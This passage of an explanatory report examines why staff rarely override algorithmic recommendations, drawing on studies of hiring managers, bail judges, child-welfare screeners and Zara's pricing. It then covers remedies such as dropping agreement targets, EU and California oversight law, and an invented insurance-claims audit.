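| Excessive trust | Many errors | Corrects few | Finds few | Has time but seldom opens the accounts | "I didn't think it needed checking." |
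| Fear | Many errors | Corrects few | Finds most | Looks closely, then accepts | "I saw it but left it." |
| Lack of time | Many errors | Corrects fewer on busy days | Finds most | Seconds per figure | "I never got to it." |

Real results will seldom fit one row, since a hurried worker may also be afraid. Each method also has problems. Planted errors need to resemble real ones, and too many will make the worker more alert than usual. The firm has to remove any the worker misses before the report goes out. It should also tell staff that it plants errors, or they will reasonably see the exercise as a trap. Time logs show that a file was open but not that anyone read it.

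Even confidential questions can't replace observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's self-reported reliance on the AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The firm can look up a growth figure later, whether or not the colleague changed it. Many other decisions prevent people from getting the evidence needed to judge them. If a company rejects an applicant because of a low test score, it never finds out how well she would have done the job.

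Suppose a hiring test recommends 700 of 1,000 applicants and managers always follow it. If 630 of the 700 do well, the company knows that 90% of the recommendations to hire were right, but not how many of the 300 rejected applicants would also have done well. If it discourages overrides, it will never find out, and staff may seem right to follow the test because no wrong rejections are visible.

Allowing overrides only partly solves this problem. If managers hire 30 of the 300 rejected applicants and 20 do well, those overrides were mostly good. But managers chose these 30 because they seemed promising, so the company can't conclude that two thirds of all 300 would have done well. It could learn about the whole group by hiring 30 at random. Random selection may be acceptable for a short temporary job, but hardly for deciding which prisoners to release or which families to investigate. Researchers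 have instead had to find places where people already disagreed with a system in different ways. Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 papers on trust calibration and found no field studies.

### Hiring managers and judges

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired, say, a yellow applicant while a green one was turned down. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. Turnover matters in these jobs because workers spend their first weeks in paid training and half leave within about 99 days. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test didn't measure, those who made more exceptions should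 have ended up with better workers.

In the firms that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers. A bigger problem is that they couldn't see job offers. If a green applicant turned down the job and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire looks like an exception even though the manager followed the test. They ran further analyses to limit this problem. The result is also about managers' overall records, so some individual exceptions may well have been good.

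*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large US city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judges see an algorithm's risk score and recommendation but can overrule it. The study measures defendants' misconduct, defined as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime.

A strict judge will see less misconduct simply because she releases fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest scores. But the judge had detained some of those people, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so defendants with similar scores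 came before both strict and lenient judges. The researchers used the change in misconduct as judges released more defendants with similar scores to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released all of them.

At the judges' existing release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. These estimates depend on the extrapolation, but other ways of extrapolating and other definitions of misconduct gave similar results.

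### Child-welfare screeners and Zara's managers

A computer fault in Allegheny County created something close to a planted-error test. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the county's child-welfare screeners between August 2016 and December 2017, when the fault gave some families the wrong risk score. The researchers could later calculate the scores the screeners should have seen.

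Screeners referred 66% of the cases marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those the system had marked by mistake. They needed a supervisor's approval to drop any of these cases, so they were somewhat more willing to seek it when the score was wrong, though they still followed most of the mistaken flags.

They did better when the score was too low. When the score shown was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. The county then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. This suggests the extra investigations were worthwhile, although nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families they never visited.

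IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) describes a study by Anna Saez de Tejada Cuenca and Felipe Caro of seven clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara, in which an algorithm recommended markdowns. In a pilot, managers who followed the recommendations increased clearance revenue by almost 6%. After Zara introduced the system worldwide, managers ignored it, sometimes more than half the time, and often cut prices sooner or further than it advised. Those who deviated more earned less revenue. Some of them may have had stock that was harder to sell, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the overrides caused the whole loss.

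Zara's managers also deviated more from recommendations when they had too many to check. This fits the idea that people in a hurry keep the answer they already have. The managers already had a rule of thumb from previous sales, which was to clear the stock quickly.

### Private information and incentives

These studies conflict less than they seem to. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether people could spot a score that the system had calculated wrongly. The hiring managers and judges had to improve on systems that, as far as we know, worked as intended, which is much harder. Vaccaro's pooled experiments also suggest that people often fail to improve on an AI that outperforms them. So an organisation shouldn't plant only absurd errors in its tests, because staff who catch every figure with an extra zero may still make things worse when they overrule a plausible forecast.

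The screeners also had useful information that the system lacked. The fault had replaced parts of some families' histories with zeros, but screeners could still read the correct records and had heard the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. If so, new staff who have always worked with a score may be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

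Most judges had private information too, but they used it badly. Angelova and colleagues found that the judges who beat the algorithm and those who didn't treated the information in its score similarly, but differed in what else they considered. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

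Incentives could explain other overrides. Zara's managers received weekly reports on their stock, whereas the algorithm was designed to raise total revenue. A manager who wanted to empty the shelves had good reason to cut prices early, even if he believed the algorithm's forecast. Zara later gave managers clearer feedback on revenue, and those who had overridden the system most began to follow it more. The recruiters at the 15 firms probably didn't supervise the people they hired, so they may have had little reason to care how long those people stayed. Hoffman and colleagues can't say how much of the result was due to bias rather than honest error.

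Incentives can also increase agreement when nobody has learned anything new. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a study by the economist Albright, who compared bail decisions in Kentucky with and without an algorithm's recommendation. The recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions behind them stayed the same. In borderline cases, recommendations to be lenient made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets judges avoid taking all the blame for a mistake. This fits the threshold for overruling a system, which depends on expected blame as well as the chance of error. An employer whose staff start agreeing with a model more often therefore can't assume that they understand it better.

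Because a minority of judges beat the algorithm, a ban on overrides would also stop the people whose overrides help. An employer could instead judge each person's record, but only with enough overrides to tell skill from luck. Suppose a clerk overrides the model 20 times a year and is right 14 times. She looks skilled, because someone whose overrides were right only half the time would do that well in just one year in 17. If penalties cut her to five overrides a year and she is right on four, someone who is right half the time would do as well in almost one year in five.

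## Changing the conditions so that people can disagree

Suppose tests show that the analyst's colleague can recognise the model's errors but leaves most of them in place at work. The firm has to change whatever stops him from correcting them, and the order of the changes matters. Giving him more time won't help until the firm stops marking him down for every change he makes to the model's output.

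The evidence for most of the remedies below is indirect. Researchers have studied the harm that haste and bad incentives cause, but they have rarely removed either from a workplace and counted the errors afterwards.

### Targets and authority

The firm should start by removing any target for agreement with the system, because such a target adds to the fixed penalty for an override. The goal naviHealth allegedly set is an extreme case, but a target can also be informal. If managers circulate a weekly list ranking staff by how many figures they changed, nobody will want to be at the top. The firm can still count overrides, as long as the count doesn't affect anyone's pay or appraisal.

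Without a target, the firm will get more bad overrides as well as more good ones. In the earlier example of a strong model and a poor checker, removing the penalties would raise the error rate from about 3% to 5.9%. A firm worried about this could reward staff for the share of delivered figures that turn out to be right, which discourages only the bad overrides. Albright's bail study supports the general idea, since judges changed their decisions when the incentives changed, even though the predictions stayed the same. But it doesn't show that errors fall when an employer drops a target.

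The firm should then name who may override the system and on what grounds. For example, it might let any analyst change a figure that a source contradicts, and let the head of research drop a forecast if she finds its assumptions unreasonable. Forecasts need a separate rule because no document can disprove them. The grounds should also cover an accurate output that answers the wrong question, such as a two-year risk score when a screener has to decide whether a child is in danger today.

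Naming people can create a bottleneck, so the head of research needs a deputy. Requiring approval may also put people off disagreeing, which could be why Allegheny County's screeners coped worse with mistaken flags than with scores that were too low. This may not be the only reason, because a screener also has more to fear from leaving a child at risk than from an unnecessary visit.

### Time and protection

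The firm should set workloads by timing real checks, including those that end in disagreement, and dividing the working day by the average time. It then has to hire more people or let some items go out unchecked and say so. There is fairly good evidence that hurried people check less, but less evidence that they go back to checking more when the pressure ends. A firm that lowers its quotas should therefore look at its time logs a few weeks later to see whether anyone is spending longer on each check.

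People who override the model in good faith also need protection. Good faith means that they had a reason, based it on the evidence available and wrote it down at the time. It can't depend on the result, because someone who overrides the model only when they are 80% sure will still be wrong one time in five.

The firm should protect good-faith agreement as well as overrides, so that a worker who checked a figure properly and accepted it isn't punished if it turns out to be wrong. If the worker expects no blame for a wrong override and there is no fixed penalty, the threshold in the formula falls to zero, and someone who cared only about blame would overrule the system at the slightest doubt. Someone who also cared about the result (with F = 1 and H = 1) would overrule it when he was just over 33% sure that it was wrong. Protecting both choices removes blame from the decision, so a conscientious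 worker overrides when he is more than 50% sure that the system is wrong.

A worker who doesn't care about the result will do whatever is quickest, which is usually to agree. This is the main drawback of protecting workers who turn out to be wrong, and it is why they have to record what they checked. There is little evidence on whether a promise of protection changes what people do. Staff may reasonably doubt the promise until they see a colleague overrule the system, turn out to be wrong, and keep his bonus.

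### Reviews and outcomes

Managers often review overrides but not agreements, which makes agreeing safer for staff. In the earlier example, only 20% of the errors that staff accepted were discovered, so they had to be 83% sure the model was wrong before overriding it was the safer choice. If the manager also reviewed a random quarter of the accepted items and caught every error in them, 40% of accepted errors would be discovered and the threshold would fall to 71%. Under the good-faith rule, the manager would mostly be looking for people who accepted items without checking them.

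The extra reviews take time, but the firm needs some of them, because without them nobody knows how many of the accepted figures are wrong.

Finally, the firm should tell people how their decisions turned out. Otherwise they can't learn which of their doubts deserve attention. This remedy has more direct evidence than the others, from Zara's managers and from people who supervised drones. But Zara's feedback may have worked by making managers care more about revenue, rather than by teaching them about the algorithm.

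Feedback can also do harm when it consists of single memorable cases, like the violent crimes that made some bail judges stricter with low-risk defendants. A monthly count of right and wrong decisions is more useful. Linking each result to the person who made the decision takes work, and some decisions, such as rejecting a job applicant, produce no result to send back.

### Asking for a judgment before showing the advice

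A firm can also change the decision procedure. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make people think before they accept advice. In one version, people had to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation; in others, they had to wait for it or ask for it. People relied significantly less on wrong advice with these steps than when they were simply shown an explanation.

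These steps required more effort from participants, who tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it. An employer who asked staff which procedure they preferred might therefore choose the one that lets the most errors through. The steps most helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, and an employer can't assume that they are the ones who most need the help.

Swaroop and colleagues later tested the same idea in their second experiment, though not independently, since Gajos worked on both studies. Answering first reduced reliance on bad advice mainly under time pressure. It also took longer, so a hurried person would finish about a quarter fewer puzzles in the same time, with an average score only two percentage points higher. A hospital might accept that tradeoff, but an office sorting routine invoices probably shouldn't.

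It is also unclear how much the procedure helps people spot wrong advice. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, people who decided first were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI, perhaps because they stuck with their own answers whether the advice was good or bad.

A sensible compromise is to ask for a first answer on a random tenth of cases. If forming one takes four minutes, this adds an average of 24 seconds per case. The firm also gets the first answers it needs to calculate each person's RAIR and RSR.

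### What the law requires

Some legal duties already apply, but most of the detailed ones lie in the future.

| Rule | What it requires | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | Limits on serious decisions based solely on automated processing | In force since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | In force, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
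| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Human oversight of high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's privacy regulations | Notices and other duties for automated decisions without real human involvement | From January 2027 |
| California's SB 947 | Human corroboration of some dismissals and discipline | From July 2027 |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent. An organisation can't avoid the rule just by having someone click "approve". In 2018 guidelines, European data-protection authorities explained that human involvement must be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency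 SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final choice.

Under the AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it in any particular situation. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This awareness may help a reviewer who trusts the system too much, but it doesn't help one who is afraid of her manager or has ten seconds per case.

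Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. A court could reasonably decide that someone who loses her bonus for overruling the system lacks authority, and that support includes enough time to check. But the article sets no minimum time for a check and leaves organisations free to organise their own resources. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

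These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Legislators said technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market before those dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company could therefore keep using an unchanged older system without meeting the duties.

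The same regulation weakened the duty in Article 4. Organisations must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The analyst's firm already has this duty, but Articles 14 and 26 probably won't cover her colleague's report even after 2027, because writing investment research isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

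California's law on dismissals is narrower but in one respect stronger. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 (the No Robo Bosses Act) on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on one, it must have a human reviewer corroborate the decision and must tell the employee in writing. The law is stronger in that the employer may not use the system's output for the decision if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading (statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). The employer could still dismiss the employee on other evidence.

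The law lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data that the system used, which is a serious weakness. If a faulty attendance record gave a driver a low score, the reviewer can open that record and find that it agrees with the score. The law also doesn't require the reviewer to have any training or spend a minimum amount of time. It bans retaliation against employees who use their rights under it or help enforce it, but this may not protect a manager who refuses to corroborate a dismissal.

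National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so employers may also argue about whether it applies to them. Once someone shows that an automated system was used in a decision, though, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This gives employers a good reason to keep records of their reviews, perhaps a better one than the civil penalty of $500 per violation.

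Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). He argued that forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency would partly address the problem (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). Under those rules, a person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the European guidelines, and SB 947 leaves it in place for businesses that the privacy rules cover.

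### Can people do what the rules expect?

All these laws assume that a person with the right training and powers can catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), arguing that the vast majority of research shows people can't reliably oversee algorithms, so rules requiring oversight have little basis in evidence. He also thinks the rules do harm, because officials who believe a human reviewer will catch the errors will feel safe adopting a flawed algorithm. When it hurts someone, the vendor and the policymakers who chose it can blame the reviewer.

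Much of the evidence on overrides supports his first claim. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm, although they had real authority to overrule it. The child-welfare screeners are a partial exception, but they had correct records that the system lacked. A reviewer who sees only the system's data doesn't have that advantage.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises. She needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does, and epistemic access, roughly an adequate understanding of the situation. She also needs self-control, meaning she can act autonomously and stay focused on the task, and fitting intentions, meaning she wants the oversight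 to work.

This partially answers Green. The Polish clerks who almost never changed a profile lacked time and feared their supervisors, so their record doesn't show what people could do under better conditions. The six remedies also match the four conditions fairly well. Named authority gives people causal power, feedback on outcomes improves their epistemic access, realistic workloads protect their attention, and dropping agreement targets gives them less reason to want the wrong thing.

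However, the reply can become impossible to refute. Whenever oversight fails, a defender can say that one of the conditions must have been missing. The judges had power and presumably meant well, so we would have to conclude that they lacked epistemic access, and our only evidence might be their bad decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring effectiveness as how much oversight reduces the likelihood or severity of harms, counting any harms the overseers introduce. An organisation can then give people good conditions, measure the remaining errors, and find that oversight doesn't work. In the same framework, effectiveness also depends on whether the errors can be detected at all, and for some tasks, such as long-range forecasts, they may not be.

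Green's second claim remains largely unanswered. Better conditions for the reviewer don't stop a vendor from blaming her, and may even make the blame more convincing, because she had the training and the time. Green proposes that government agencies be required to justify the use of an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they adopt it. That seems right for decisions about bail or benefits, but it would be excessive for a retailer's growth figures, where the firm can look up the answers and test its own checking for a few hundred pounds.

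### An audit of a claims office

In this invented example, 12 clerks at an insurance office decide 720 household claims a day. A model recommends whether to pay each claim, and the clerks overrule 2% of its recommendations. The auditor goes through the remedies in order.

| Subject | What the auditor finds | What the office changes |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Clerks lose part of their bonus if they agree with the model on fewer than 97% of claims. | It drops the target and bases the bonus on correct decisions in a random sample. |
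| Authority | The manual lets clerks overrule the model "where appropriate", but the software asks for a team leader's code. | Any clerk may overrule it on claims up to £5,000 if the file contradicts it or it missed a relevant fact. Two named senior clerks decide larger claims and doubtful cases. |
| Time | Each clerk gets 60 claims in a seven-hour day, or seven minutes per claim. Proper checks take 10.5 minutes on average. | Each clerk gets 40 claims. |
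| Protection | Two clerks got warnings for overrides that turned out to be wrong, although both had recorded sensible reasons. | It withdraws the warnings and judges both overrides and agreements by the check the clerk recorded. |
| Reviews | Team leaders review all 14 or so overrides a day and none of the roughly 700 agreements. | A reviewer who can't see the earlier answers also decides 200 accepted claims a month. |
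| Outcomes | Another department handles appeals, and the clerks never hear the results. | Each clerk gets a monthly count of decisions that a review or appeal reversed. |

The auditor got the 10.5-minute average by timing a sample of checks. They took nine minutes when the clerk agreed with the model and 24 minutes when the clerk disagreed, which happened on 10% of claims. At 40 claims each, the clerks can check 480 of the day's 720 claims. The office pays the other 240 without a check, choosing the smallest claims that the model recommends paying, and records that nobody checked them. These payments average £80. Checking them would require six more clerks, at about £900 a day in total, and would save only £768 a day if 5% of the payments are wrong and a check would catch 80% of the errors. A clerk still checks every claim that the model recommends refusing.

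The first blind review finds 12 wrong decisions among 200 accepted claims, or 6%. At that rate, the clerks had been passing on about 42 errors a day while their team leaders examined 14 overrides. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%. A drop to six errors in the next month's sample could easily be luck, so the office decides to compare six-month totals.

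A rise in overrides alone doesn't show that the changes worked. If overrides rise but the error rate doesn't fall, the clerks may be overruling the model on the wrong claims, and the office should plant errors to see which ones they can recognise. If the clerks have enough time and face no penalty for disagreeing but still miss most of the planted errors, the office should stop using the model's recommendations to refuse claims until it has a better model or a better way to check.
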